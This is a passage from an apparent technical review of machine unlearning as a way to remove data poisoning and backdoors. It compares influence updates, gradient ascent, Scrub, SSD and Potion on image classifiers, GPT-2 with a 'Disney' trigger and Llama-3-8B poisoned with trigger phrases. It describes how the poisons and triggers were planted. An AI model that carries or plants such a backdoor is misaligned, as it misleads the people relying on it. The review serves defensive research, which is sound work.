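A follow-up paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), derives how the errors scale for a linear classifier trained on random data. When k of n training examples are removed at random and the model has d parameters, the Newton update's average error grows like kd/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. When d is much larger than k, the influence update's error is larger by a factor of about √(d/k), or roughly ten times with 100 parameters per removed example. For the worst choice of examples, the Newton error also contains a term in k². An attacker's poisons may be closer to that case than a random sample would be.

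The Newton update takes more computation because each new flagged set requires inverting a new Hessian. Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaled influence function is a compromise that takes the Newton step for each example separately and adds up the results. In a linear classifier, this only means dividing each example's influence by 1 − h, where h is the share of the curvature in the example's own direction that the example itself supplies. They tested it on a poison, a picture of a car that they mislabelled "truck" and added to the training set. The ordinary influence estimate understated the effect of removing the picture, and the rescaled estimate was much closer.

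Adding separate steps works best if different examples affect the model in different directions, and their proof assumes roughly that. Poisons that share a trigger may break this assumption. The mean example breaks it because all five poisons shift the mean in the same direction. There, rescaling improves the influence update only from 0.025 to 0.020, while the joint Newton update reaches 0.

### Why deep networks are harder

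The derivation assumed that training had reached a minimum and that there is only one. Deep networks usually satisfy neither condition. Developers stop training early, so the gradients do not quite cancel, and in some directions the loss curves downwards. Dividing by a negative curvature reverses the step in that direction. Koh and Liang deal with this by replacing the loss near the trained parameters with a convex quadratic approximation. Warnecke and colleagues use a common remedy called damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian. This stabilises the calculation but shortens the step, most of all in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

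The update's target is also less clear. Two training runs on the same data can end in different minima, so there is no single retrained model to match. When Koh and Liang tested their estimates on a small convolutional network, they removed one example at a time and continued training from the existing parameters. The resulting network is easier to match than one retrained from a new random start.

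The Hessian is another obstacle. Warnecke and colleagues' image classifier has 1.8 million parameters, which is small for a modern network, but its Hessian would have more than three trillion entries and take up about 13 terabytes. Koh and Liang avoid storing it by using a series,

H⁻¹g = g + (I − H)g + (I − H)²g + …,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each term requires only the product of the Hessian and a vector, and a computer can calculate that about as cheaply as a gradient. They estimate each term from a single randomly chosen training example. The series converges only if every curvature lies between 0 and 2, so developers scale the loss down and add damping first. Every one of these steps moves the result further from the true Newton update.

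Some developers reduce the problem by updating only the last layers. This is sound if the earlier layers were trained on clean public data, as in Guo and colleagues' scene classifier. But if the whole network was trained on the poisons, the earlier layers may still detect the trigger. *PUMA* (2022) objects to last-layer removal in general because the network learned its internal representations from data that included the deleted examples, and adjusting the final layer does not change those representations.

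All these methods also rely on a local approximation, which becomes less accurate the further the parameters have to move. Removing hundreds of flagged examples that all teach the same rule requires a larger move than removing a single record. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that poisons shift a network's parameters unusually far.

Rubinstein and Hopkins write that significant questions remain about the accuracy of both updates in neural networks. Li and colleagues found that leading influence estimates often fail to trace a backdoored prediction to the poisons that caused it. Their own method uses influence scores only to choose the flagged set. For language models, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that nobody can cleanly isolate the influence of one data point, because many contexts share the same parameters. It also cites experiments in which targeted prompts extracted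 memorised information after an influence-based update.

### Tests on corrupted networks

Warnecke and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of influence updates on a poisoned deep network. They swapped labels between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and trucks, and trained a convolutional network that reaches 87% accuracy on clean data. The attack lowered accuracy by about 10% on average. They then gave each method the mislabeled examples and their correct labels, so r was 1. To fit the calculation into memory, they applied the corrections in batches of 512 and updated only the last, fully connected layers.

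With 2,500 wrong labels, the first-order and second-order updates both brought accuracy close to its original level. The results got steadily worse as the number of wrong labels rose, and at 10,000 neither update repaired the model sufficiently. The first-order update took about 10 seconds, the second-order update 20.8 seconds, and retraining more than 15 minutes. With 5,000 wrong labels, accuracy after the repair stayed about the same as the network grew from 1.8 million to 42 million parameters.

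However, one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected training data took about 10 seconds and gave comparable accuracy, so the influence calculation offered no advantage. The test also involved no trigger. Swapped labels hurt accuracy on ordinary pictures, and further training on correct labels directly counteracts that damage.

The result was different when Warnecke and colleagues tested planted text. They inserted a made-up telephone number many times into *Alice in Wonderland* and trained a small language model on the book until it completed the surrounding sentence with the number. Using either influence-based update to replace the digits with ordinary words made the number practically impossible to extract. Fine-tuning on the corrected text often left it extractable, and results varied widely between runs. The first-order update was about a thousand times faster than retraining,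 but the model's general accuracy began to fall as the number of corrected passages rose.

Influence updates may therefore be more useful for removing a specific memorised response than for repairing general damage. A backdoor resembles both problems, since the model gives a fixed response, but gives it even to inputs that were not in its training data. Warnecke and colleagues did not test influence updates on a backdoor.

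### Influence scores as weights for unlearning

Large language models have billions of parameters, so even approximate Hessian calculations take a great deal of computation. *RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses influence estimates only to weight each example during a short round of further training, not to calculate the update directly.

The developer supplies a small flagged set and a buffer of examples known to be clean, about three times as large. RapidUn then works in three stages:

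1. An existing estimator called RapidIn calculates how much each example influences every other one, both within the two sets and between them.
2. These numbers become a fixed weight for each example. In outline, a poison gets more weight if it strongly influences other poisons and has little effect on clean examples. A clean example gets more weight if it supports other clean examples and has little effect on poisons. Limits on the weights prevent a few extreme estimates from dominating.
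3. The model trains with weighted gradient ascent on the poisons and weighted gradient descent on the clean buffer. Only LoRA adapters change, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to the frozen model.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B using the Dolly-15k instruction dataset. They poisoned about 10% of the training examples by adding trigger phrases to the instructions and replacing the answers with science-fiction nonsense. They gave RapidUn about 40 of the 799 poisons, so r was roughly 0.05, and measured attack success on both the training triggers and held-out variants of them.

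The baselines used the same adapters and the same small sets of examples. One trained on the clean buffer alone, and another combined gradient ascent and descent without weights. Fisher forgetting penalised changes to parameters that were important according to an approximate curvature measure, and LoReUn weighted the poisons by their loss instead of their influence. Perplexity in the table measures how poorly the model predicts correct answers to clean instructions, so lower is better.

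| Method | Attack success, training triggers | Attack success, held-out triggers | Clean perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 84.4% | 46.2% | 50.5 |
| Clean buffer only | 86.0% | 47.2% | 54.6 |
| Fisher forgetting | 83.0% | 43.7% | 45.3 |
| Unweighted ascent and descent | 25.3% | 13.2% | 45.3 |
| LoReUn | 21.4% | 12.5% | 44.9 |
| RapidUn | 15.3% | 9.6% | 44.6 |
| Retraining without any poisons | 5.0% | 4.5% | 30.6 |

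Most of the improvement comes from gradient ascent itself, which lowers attack success on the training triggers by 59 points. Influence weights lower it by another 10 points, nearly all from influence within the poison set and within the clean set. Leaving out the influence between the two sets raises attack success only from 15.3% to 16.3%, about as much as repeated runs vary. The weights help more when the developer knows fewer poisons. With ten known poisons, attack success was 24% for RapidUn and 39% for the unweighted version.

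RapidUn did much worse on a larger dataset, Alpaca-57k, where it lowered attack success on the training triggers by 29.0 percentage points, compared with 96.7 for retraining. The poisoned model's attack success must have been at least 96.7%, so the triggers still worked more than two-thirds of the time after RapidUn. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that RapidUn ran 77 times faster than retraining, in about eight minutes instead of ten hours, but that speed is of limited value to a developer whose model still has a working backdoor.

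The comparison with retraining, however, favors retraining. Zhao and colleagues removed every poisoned example before retraining, but on Dolly-15k they gave RapidUn only 40 of them, about one in twenty. A developer who had found only those 40 could not produce the retrained model in the table. None of the baselines is a model retrained with only the known poisons removed.

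## Do unlearning methods work when every poison is known?

When the developer has flagged every poison (r = 1), retraining is certain to work, so the remaining question is whether a method that uses less compute can produce much the same model. This should be the easiest version of the problem, because the retain set is clean.

### Continued training on the retain set

The simplest method is fine-tuning: delete the flagged examples and carry on training the existing model. Write θ for the parameters, η for the step size and g_R for the average gradient of a small batch from the retain set. Each step is

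θ ← θ − η g_R(θ).

Deleting a few hundred of 50,000 training examples should move the minimum of the loss only slightly, so a few more passes over the data ought to reach the new minimum.

Some variants update only the last few layers, which takes less compute but leaves the earlier layers unchanged. The developer either continues training the last layers or resets them to random values before training them.

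Noisy gradient descent updates every layer and adds a fresh random vector ξ to each gradient:

θ ← θ − η (g_R(θ) + ξ).

The noise moves the parameters in all directions, including those in which the clean data has no gradient, so it can weaken traces of the poisons that fine-tuning does not change. But too much noise also damages what the model should keep.

### Training backwards on the poisons

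Gradient ascent needs only the flagged set. With g_F for the gradient on flagged examples, each step raises the model's error on them:

θ ← θ + η g_F(θ).

The earlier example of a mean shows how this differs from fine-tuning. Ninety-five measurements are 0, five poisons are 10, and the poisoned estimate is 0.5. At that point the gradients of the two groups cancel, so a step down the retain set's loss is the same as a step up the poisons' loss. The two methods separate after that. With a step size of 0.01 on the summed loss, the estimates are:

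| Steps | Fine-tuning on the zeros | Gradient ascent on the tens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.001 | −0.47 |
| 3 | 0.000 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 0.000 | −5.47 |

Fine-tuning slows down near the right answer and stops there, whereas gradient ascent speeds up and overshoots, because the error on the poisons grows with every step. The developer has to stop gradient ascent at the right moment, and the method doesn't indicate when that is.

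In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) tested gradient ascent on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They ran it with many settings, both alone and alternating with training on the retain set, and compared the results with 100 retrained networks. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. Some runs made the model forget ten random examples without damaging it, but a developer with no retrained model for comparison could not tell which.

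An older version of the idea, Amnesiac unlearning, subtracts the actual parameter updates that came from batches with flagged examples. The developer must have saved those updates during training. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a benchmark of 23 unlearning methods, reports that storing them took 428 GB for one small image classifier.

NegGrad+ combines ascent and descent in a single objective. With L_R and L_F for the average loss on the retain set and the flagged set, it minimises

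β L_R(θ) − (1 − β) L_F(θ),

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The retain set now pulls against the ascent, but the balance point is still not the retrained model. In the example of the mean, β = 0.999 gives an estimate of −0.01, which is nearly right. At β = 0.95 the estimate is −0.56, slightly worse than no repair, and at β = 0.5 or below there is no minimum at all.

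In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) derive this gap for linear regression in general. The gap grows with the weight on the ascent term and with the retrained model's error on the flagged labels. That error is large for a patched dog labelled "airplane", so the method pushes the model further from "airplane" than retraining would. This may do no harm on patched pictures, but it also affects other inputs. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) show that the damage is greatest near the flagged examples. When they used gradient ascent to delete the handwritten 9s from a digit classifier, the digits that the network represented most similarly to a 9 lost the most accuracy.

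The ascent term is also risky for classifiers because their usual loss has no upper limit. Even with a small weight, the term can eventually outweigh everything the retain set contributes.

### Teacher and student methods

Scrub and Bad Teacher train the model on another network's outputs. The network that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model under repair, which starts as a copy of the original, is the student. Write p₀(x) for the probabilities that the original model gives to the classes for input x, and p_θ(x) for the student's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Scrub minimises

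average over the retain set of [ D(p₀, p_θ) + ordinary loss ] − average over the flagged set of D(p₀, p_θ).

*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), which introduced Scrub, explains that the formula includes the retain set because pushing the student away from the teacher on the flagged examples alone also made the student worse on the rest of the data.

The teacher is the weak point when removing poisons, because it is the poisoned model. This matters little for a patch backdoor, since the teacher correctly classifies pictures without the patch. If the attack has also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, the problem is more serious, because the student copies some of the behaviour that needs repair.

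Bad Teacher uses a second teacher, a randomly initialised network with outputs p_rand, and minimises

average over the retain set of D(p₀, p_θ) + average over the flagged set of D(p_rand, p_θ).

Both terms are distances to fixed targets, so training can converge, whereas gradient ascent cannot. But the target for the flagged set is still wrong, because a model retrained without the poisons would classify a patched dog as a dog, while the random network only guesses. *RULER* (2026) tested a simplified version of Bad Teacher on tabular data with 1% of the records flagged, and found that it moved the flagged records further from the retained ones than four other approximate methods did.

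Dolgova and Stich analyse a method similar to Bad Teacher, which trains the model on the retain set and on the flagged examples with random labels. In their logistic model, the repaired model agrees with the retrained one on every retained example. It can still disagree on new inputs that resemble the flagged ones, which are the inputs that matter for removing a backdoor.

### Eight methods with the complete poison set

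Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods, giving each one every poison and up to 10% of the original training's computation. The methods were fine-tuning, two variants of it that train only the last three layers, noisy gradient descent, gradient ascent, NegGrad+, Scrub, and Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks weights instead of training further. They did not test Bad Teacher, and they did not use every method in every experiment.

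They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes over the data, so each repair could use ten passes. They also used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 355 million parameters. They trained it for ten passes on 25,000 IMDb film reviews to classify each review as positive or negative, so each repair could use one pass.

**Indiscriminate poisoning.** The poisons were made with the Gradient Canceling attack, with no limit on how much it could change the pixels. Pawelczyk and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten passes of repair.

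| Method | 750 poisons | 1,000 poisons | 1,250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| Scrub | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Fine-tuning, last three layers | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Last three layers reset and retrained | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent or NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining without the poisons | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

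Fine-tuning recovered 80% of the lost accuracy with 750 poisons and 87% with 1,250, while Scrub recovered 50% and 74%. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that Scrub "completely fails" against this attack, which seems inconsistent with their own results. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the classifier to random guessing.

Both last-layer variants left the model worse than it was without repair. When the layers were reset, unfinished training may be part of the reason, since accuracy with 750 poisons was still rising, from 29.31% after two passes to 49.90% after ten.

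The accuracy listed for retraining rises from 87.04% to 89.24% as the repair budget grows from two passes to ten, although full retraining should not depend on that budget. The results also list noisy gradient descent at 10% accuracy, yet the same method kept accuracy near 87% in another test on the same kind of network. These oddities make the exact accuracy gap to retraining less certain, but the ranking of fine-tuning and Scrub is probably reliable.

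**Targeted poisoning.** This test used 750 poisons made with the Witches' Brew attack, which makes the model misclassify one chosen picture. The attack worked on only about 30 of 100 randomly chosen targets, so only those could be used to test the repairs. Fine-tuning and its last-layer variants kept the model accurate but did little or nothing to correct the misclassification, and Scrub failed too. Gradient ascent removed some of the effect but lowered test accuracy by well over 10 points. Accuracy probably fell because the poisons are all correctly labelled pictures from a single class, so raising the model's error on them teaches it to get that class wrong.

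Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a backdoor into GPT-2 using the trigger word "Disney", which occurs in 355 of the training reviews. They changed the answer for those reviews from "positive" or "negative" to "Disney", then counted how often the model gave that answer to the 58 test reviews containing the word. None of the six unlearning methods they tried removed the backdoor. Resetting the last layers did the most damage, leaving the model unable to produce usable text and reducing its accuracy to zero.

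**Gaussian poisons** are correctly labelled pictures with faint random noise added. They cause no misbehaviour and are used only to test whether the model's gradients still carry a trace of the noise. The table gives the share of 750 poisons that the test recognises at a 1% false alarm rate. A model with no trace left would score 1%.

| Method (ResNet-18) | Poisons recognised | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
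| No repair | 2.8% | not given |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| Fine-tuning, last three layers | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| Last three layers reset and retrained | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 1.5% | 87.3% |
| Retraining without the poisons | 1.0% | 89.9% |

Noisy gradient descent did best, removing most of the trace while leaving the model 2.6 points less accurate than retraining. Gradient ascent's large loss of accuracy makes sense because these poisons are a random sample of ordinary pictures. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that a retrained model's accuracy on a random flagged set is close to its test accuracy. For 750 examples, the two are within five points of each other with at least 95% probability. The retrained model therefore gets about nine in ten of these pictures right, so a method that drives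 up the error on them moves the model away from the retrained one.

The ranking did not hold for GPT-2. With 2.5% of the reviews poisoned and a 10% false-alarm rate, noisy gradient descent cut the recognised share from 14.3% to 11.0%, but accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for retraining. Scrub cut the share to 13.0%, with a similar loss of accuracy. With 1.5% poisoned, neither method made a clear difference.

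This leftover trace changes hardly any predictions, so it matters more for privacy than for repair. The Witches' Brew and "Disney" results are stronger evidence against using these methods for repair.

### Do poisons move a model too far, or in the wrong direction?

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. One is that poisons may move the parameters much further than the same number of clean examples would, so a method with a tenth of the training budget runs out of steps before it can undo the move. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) starts from a related idea, that unlearning begins close to a local optimum and fails if the updates stay near it.

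To test this, they trained a logistic classifier on features from a clean ResNet-18, once with 384 poisons in the data and once without. They then did the same with 384 random clean examples. Removing the poisons changed the parameters much more than removing the clean examples did, for both indiscriminate and targeted attacks.

The network results fit this explanation only in part. Against 750 indiscriminate poisons, fine-tuning improved with every increase in budget:

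| Passes of fine-tuning | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 83.67% | 85.86% | 86.81% | 87.31% | 87.71% |

That looks like a model still moving toward a distant point. With the Gaussian poisons, the benefit of more training depended on the method. Noisy gradient descent cut the share of recognised poisons from 2.0% after six passes to 1.5% after ten. Resetting the last layers instead left it at 2.5% after six passes and 2.6% after ten. Distance also cannot explain why fine-tuning worked well against indiscriminate poisons but badly against targeted ones, since both kinds moved the logistic classifier a long way.

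The other explanation is that poisons may move the parameters in directions that the gradients of clean data do not reach. Suppose, for example, that a linear classifier has an input that is 1 when the attacker's patch is present and 0 otherwise, and that training on the poisons has given this input a large weight in favour of "airplane". The gradient for a weight is the prediction error multiplied by its input. On clean pictures the input is always 0, so the gradient is also 0 and fine-tuning on them never changes the weight. Retraining from zero avoids the problem because nothing makes the weight grow.

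Weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would eventually remove the backdoor. But with Pawelczyk and colleagues' fine-tuning settings, and assuming batches of 128 pictures, ten passes would shrink the weight by only about 2%.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, prove a general version for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Let P be the projection onto the directions that the fine-tuning data covers. Then

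fine-tuned parameters = (I − P) × original parameters + P × parameters that fit the retain set.

The first term remains however long the fine-tuning lasts. In their model, the fine-tuned parameters still fit the deleted examples perfectly. They saw a similar effect when they deleted a whole class from a CIFAR-10 network. The retrained network misclassified all the deleted pictures, while the fine-tuned network misclassified only 8.36% of them.

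Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the direction explanation on synthetic data for a linear regression, with 10,000 examples and 1,000 input dimensions. Clean inputs varied strongly in 50 of the dimensions and very little in the other 950. After adding 1,000 indiscriminate poisons, they found that the clean data's gradients were nearly at right angles to the move needed to undo the poisoning. When they instead removed 3,200 clean examples, enough to require a move of the same length, the clean gradients pointed partly in the direction needed.

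This design makes the result likely, because clean data does little to oppose the poisons in 950 of the dimensions. The clean gradients there are weak but not zero, so fine-tuning would eventually remove the poisons' effect, but roughly 10,000 times more slowly than in the other 50 dimensions. The test therefore only partly separates the problem of direction from the problem of distance.

The direction test also used indiscriminate poisons, the kind that fine-tuning repaired best in the real network, and the explanation does not fit them well. In a linear model, shifting the weights at right angles to every clean input changes no prediction on clean inputs, so such a shift could hide a backdoor but could not lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, as indiscriminate poisons do. The explanation is more convincing for backdoors and targeted attacks, but Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test it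 on those.

They conclude that a successful method has to use the gradients of the poisons. That may be necessary, but it is not enough, because gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and Scrub all use the poisons and each failed against at least one attack.

### Better results for poisons with false labels

*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", cites these experiments as evidence that unlearning often fails to remove poisoned behaviour across attacks and models. But Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test the attack in the opening example, a patch backdoor in an image classifier. Most of the methods that Li, Thuraisingham and Wei tested on this attack removed the backdoor.

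They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after stamping a 4×4 patch on 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures and relabelling those as class zero. They then gave each method all 5,000 poisons. Nearly every method, including Scrub, Bad Teacher and Selective Synaptic Dampening, brought attack success down to a low level and kept accuracy on clean pictures high. The retrained model scores about 10% on their measure of attack success, because a tenth of the test pictures belong to class zero. They name five exceptions. L-CODEC applies an influence-style update to a selected subset of the parameters, and its repaired model put every picture in class zero. The other four came from entries in a public unlearning competition in 2023. Three of them left attack success high, and the fourth left it at 35%.

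Both of Warnecke and colleagues' influence-based updates were among the successes; their own study did not include a backdoor test. The second-order result should be replicated, though, because in the same benchmark that update hardly changed the model when used to forget ordinary examples. Even after it was used to delete an entire class, the model still classified all of that class's training pictures as before.

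Li, Thuraisingham and Wei also swapped labels between pairs of classes, in 2,500 or 5,000 pictures, and here the results were more mixed:

- Scrub was among the most effective methods at both doses. It restored test accuracy and stopped the model from reproducing the false labels.
- With 2,500 wrong labels, both influence-based updates restored test accuracy, but the model still gave the false labels on many of the poisoned pictures. With 5,000, the benchmark counts both updates as effective.
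- Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the 2,500 false labels at the cost of general accuracy.
- A method that prunes the network and then fine-tunes it with a penalty on large weights gave the best balance at 5,000 wrong labels, but at 2,500 it left many of the false labels in place.

The two studies agree that no method works reliably against every attack. They disagree most visibly about Scrub, one of only two approximate methods that both tested. The other, Selective Synaptic Dampening, worked on the patch but on none of the attacks that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried it against. *MUBox* does not include plain fine-tuning, gradient ascent or NegGrad+, so it cannot confirm or contradict the results for those. *Δ-Influence* reports a contrary result for fine-tuning.

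The type of poison probably accounts for much of the disagreement. A patched picture shows the trigger and carries a false label, so pushing the model away from that label on 5,000 such pictures works directly against the link the attacker planted between trigger and label. In Witches' Brew, the labels are correct and the targeted picture is not in the flagged set, so pushing the model away from the flagged labels means pushing it away from correct ones, and affects the target only indirectly. Unlearning can still fail when the labels are false, as it did with the "Disney" reviews, where GPT-2 kept its backdoor.

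The method that prunes and then fine-tunes removed the patch backdoor, although it trains only on the retain set and so, according to the direction explanation, should have left the backdoor intact. Pruning and the penalty shrink weights that clean data does not need, which could include those that respond to the patch. If so, fine-tuning alone may fail because nothing shrinks the unused weights, and a developer could shrink them without any gradients from the poisons.

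The results in *MUBox* have two limitations. First, its 10% poison dose is far above the 1.5% to 2.5% that Pawelczyk and colleagues used, and gives each method thousands of examples of the trigger. Second, its backdoor test measures attack success, not corrected accuracy. A student that guesses at random on patched pictures would pass the test, and Bad Teacher's objective encourages such guessing.

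The possible savings are large. In a separate test with 1,000 flagged examples, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei measured each method's running time as a share of full retraining:

| Method | Running time relative to retraining |
|---|---|
| First-order influence update | 0.008% |
| Bad Teacher | 0.4% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 0.8% |
| Second-order influence update | 1.2% |
| Scrub | 3% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 6% |
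| SISA with five shards | 96.5% |
| L-CODEC | 820% |

A developer who knows every poison can therefore try Scrub first and retrain if the backdoor survives, since trying Scrub adds only about 3% to the compute needed for the repair.

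## Can a poison be removed when only a few of its examples are known?

When a poison uses a simple visual trigger, such as a patch, several methods can remove most of the backdoor even if the developer has found only a tenth of the poisons. One of these methods often works with a single example. The most successful methods either avoid training on the retain set or let the model learn the trigger in a part of the network that the developer then discards. Retraining would teach the model the trigger again, because the retain set still contains the missed poisons. Wrong labels without a trigger are harder to repair, and fewer methods work on them.

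### Shrinking the weights that respond to the trigger

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) assumes that a network stores what it learns from unusual examples in a small number of parameters. The developer first measures how important each parameter is to a set of examples, using the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. In practice, this means squaring the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the parameter and averaging over the set.

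Write I_F for a parameter's importance to the flagged set, I_S for its importance to all the training data, t for a threshold and λ for a dampening constant. If I_F is greater than t × I_S, the parameter changes to

new value = old value × min( λ × I_S / I_F, 1 ).

Otherwise it stays as it is.

Suppose a weight of 0.8 has an importance of 50 to the flagged set and 1 to all the data. If the threshold is 10, SSD shrinks this weight because the ratio of its importances, 50, exceeds the threshold. With λ = 1, SSD multiplies the weight by 1/50, which reduces it to 0.016. A weight with importances of 6 and 2 has a ratio of only 3, so SSD leaves it unchanged.

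The missed poisons are still in the training data and raise I_S, but Schoepf and Foster point out that averaging over the whole dataset dilutes their effect. In the opening example, 500 of the 50,000 pictures are poisons. Suppose a weight has an importance of 100 on every poison and zero on every clean picture. Its average importance over all the data is 1, so the ratio is 100, whether the developer has flagged all 500 poisons or only five. The dilution depends on poisons being rare. If a fifth of the pictures were poisoned, the ratio would be only 5, and SSD would not change the weight unless the developer lowered the threshold.

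Goel and colleagues found that SSD, which removed the patch backdoor at r = 0.1, also worked at low discovery rates on the lymph-node scans. But averaged over all discovery rates, it lowered retain accuracy by 8.94 points on CIFAR-10, from 90.52%, and by 3.25 points on CIFAR-100, from 73.79%. No other method in the benchmark lowered retain accuracy after the patch attack.

The loss of accuracy may be partly due to how Goel and colleagues chose SSD's settings. They gave equal weight to accuracy on a validation set and the share of flagged pictures whose classification changed. But some flagged pictures really are airplanes, and changing the model's correct answers on those means damaging it. Schoepf and Foster suspect that this explains some of the sharpest drops in accuracy, which reached 20 points.

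### Why confused labels are harder to remove

SSD did not help with interclass confusion at any discovery rate. On CIFAR-10, no combination of settings gave a higher corrected accuracy than leaving the model alone. Applying SSD still reduced retain accuracy by 1.63 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.43 points on CIFAR-100.

To find out why, Goel and colleagues compared the importance ratios of all the weights under the two attacks. With the patch, a few weights had extreme ratios of around 800. With interclass confusion, the highest was below 200. (They divide by importance to the retain set, which contains fewer poisons as r rises, so their ratios can exceed the 100 in the example above.)

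The patch is a feature that clean pictures don't have, so the network can connect it to "airplane" through a few dedicated weights. Older defences rely on this when they disable a backdoor by pruning a small number of weights. Confusion between cats and dogs affects the features the network uses to recognise every cat and dog, so shrinking the weights behind those features damages correct classifications along with wrong ones.

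Two histograms are weak evidence for this explanation, but it is more convincing than attributing the difference to the amount of corruption. On CIFAR-10 the label swap affected ten times as many pictures as the patch, but on CIFAR-100 the two attacks were the same size and SSD still failed on the swapped labels.

Scrub can work with fewer known poisons when the data has only two classes. In a ten-class problem, pushing the model's answer for a patched dog away from "airplane" leaves nine possible answers, eight of them wrong. The lymph-node data has two classes, so moving away from the wrong answer leaves only the correct one. Goel and colleagues predicted that Scrub would do well there, and it substantially improved corrected accuracy even when the developer had found fewer of the poisons, while fine-tuning, Bad Teacher and retraining still needed most of them. On the ten-class data, Scrub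 removed the backdoor only at high discovery rates and with the right settings.

### A more robust measure of importance

Small errors in SSD's importance estimates can damage a model. Suppose a weight's true importance is 0.6 for the flagged set and 0.5 for all the data. The ratio is 1.2, so the weight should stay unchanged. If SSD mistakenly estimates the second value as 0.01, the ratio becomes 60, and SSD shrinks a weight that the model needs for ordinary pictures.

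In Potion, Schoepf and Foster keep SSD's rule for shrinking weights but estimate importance differently. They start from an earlier variant of SSD called Loss-Free, which measures how strongly a parameter affects the network's output and does not need labels. Write ‖f(x)‖ for the length of the output vector for input x. Then

Loss-Free importance = average of | ∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ |,

Potion importance = average of | ∂‖f(x)‖ / ∂θᵢ |.

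Potion's only change is that it does not square the length of the output vector, ‖f(x)‖. The derivative of ‖f(x)‖² is 2‖f(x)‖ times the derivative of ‖f(x)‖, so squaring gives extra weight to examples with long output vectors. If one example's output is ten times as long as another's, squaring multiplies its relative contribution by ten. In a simulation with random outputs, Schoepf and Foster found that squaring, cubing or taking the square root of the length produced more extreme importance values than using the length itself.

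Potion also sets the threshold automatically by shrinking more and more weights until the model stops giving most of the flagged pictures their false labels. The table shows what each change contributes on Goel and colleagues' patch benchmark. All figures except those in the last column are averages over ten discovery rates, three poison sizes and both CIFAR datasets.

| Method | Poison healed | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Poison healed with one known poison |
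|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.24% | 0 | 18.24% |
| Retraining | 40.68% | +0.04 | 19.49% |
| SSD, settings from Goel and colleagues' search | 83.41% | −5.68 | 18.24% |
| SSD with Potion's automatic search | 87.52% | −3.76 | 18.24% |
| Loss-Free with Potion's automatic search | 92.49% | −2.62 | 60.60% |
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 | 68.01% |

Most of the improvement in healing comes from the automatic search and from measuring outputs instead of losses. Leaving out the square adds only about one more point of healing, but it nearly halves the damage to clean accuracy. Potion's healing score also varies less across the tests, with a standard deviation of 2 points compared with 14 for SSD.

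In the single-example test, the developer has found only one of 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned pictures. SSD has no effect, while Potion heals about two-thirds of the poison. Potion's healing fell to 50% when Schoepf and Foster made its search steps smaller and rose to 81% when they made them larger. The search stops as soon as the one flagged picture's label changes, although other patched pictures may still trigger the backdoor. Larger steps tend to go further than that picture requires, which helps remove the rest of the poison.

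Potion took 11.3 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 141 seconds for retraining and 4.4 seconds for one run of SSD. Calculating the importances takes more than four seconds, but the developer does this only once. Each further step of the search takes about 0.2 seconds.

Schoepf and Foster then used the same settings on vision transformers with three kinds of trigger. The table compares the share of poison healed.

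| Dataset and trigger | Retraining | Potion | Potion with one known poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, fixed patch | 25.82% | 97.28% | 72.23% |
| Imagenette, moving patch | 65.43% | 97.67% | no effect |
| Imagenette, sine wave | 26.15% | 80.78% | 23.61% |
| ImageNet, fixed patch | 39.80% | 70.83% | 38.26% |
| ImageNet, sine wave | 65.11% | 68.00% | 55.86% |

In these tests Potion lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 points. It clearly outperformed retraining on patches, but on the ImageNet sine wave the difference was only three points. SSD with the automatic search healed more of the sine wave poison than Potion did (75.74%), but it lowered clean accuracy by 6.2 points. Schoepf and Foster suggest that a sine wave is harder to remove because it blends into the whole picture, whereas a patch occupies a separate area.

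They did not test Potion on wrong labels, since they considered those too irregular for this kind of repair.

### Moving the corruption into spare neurons

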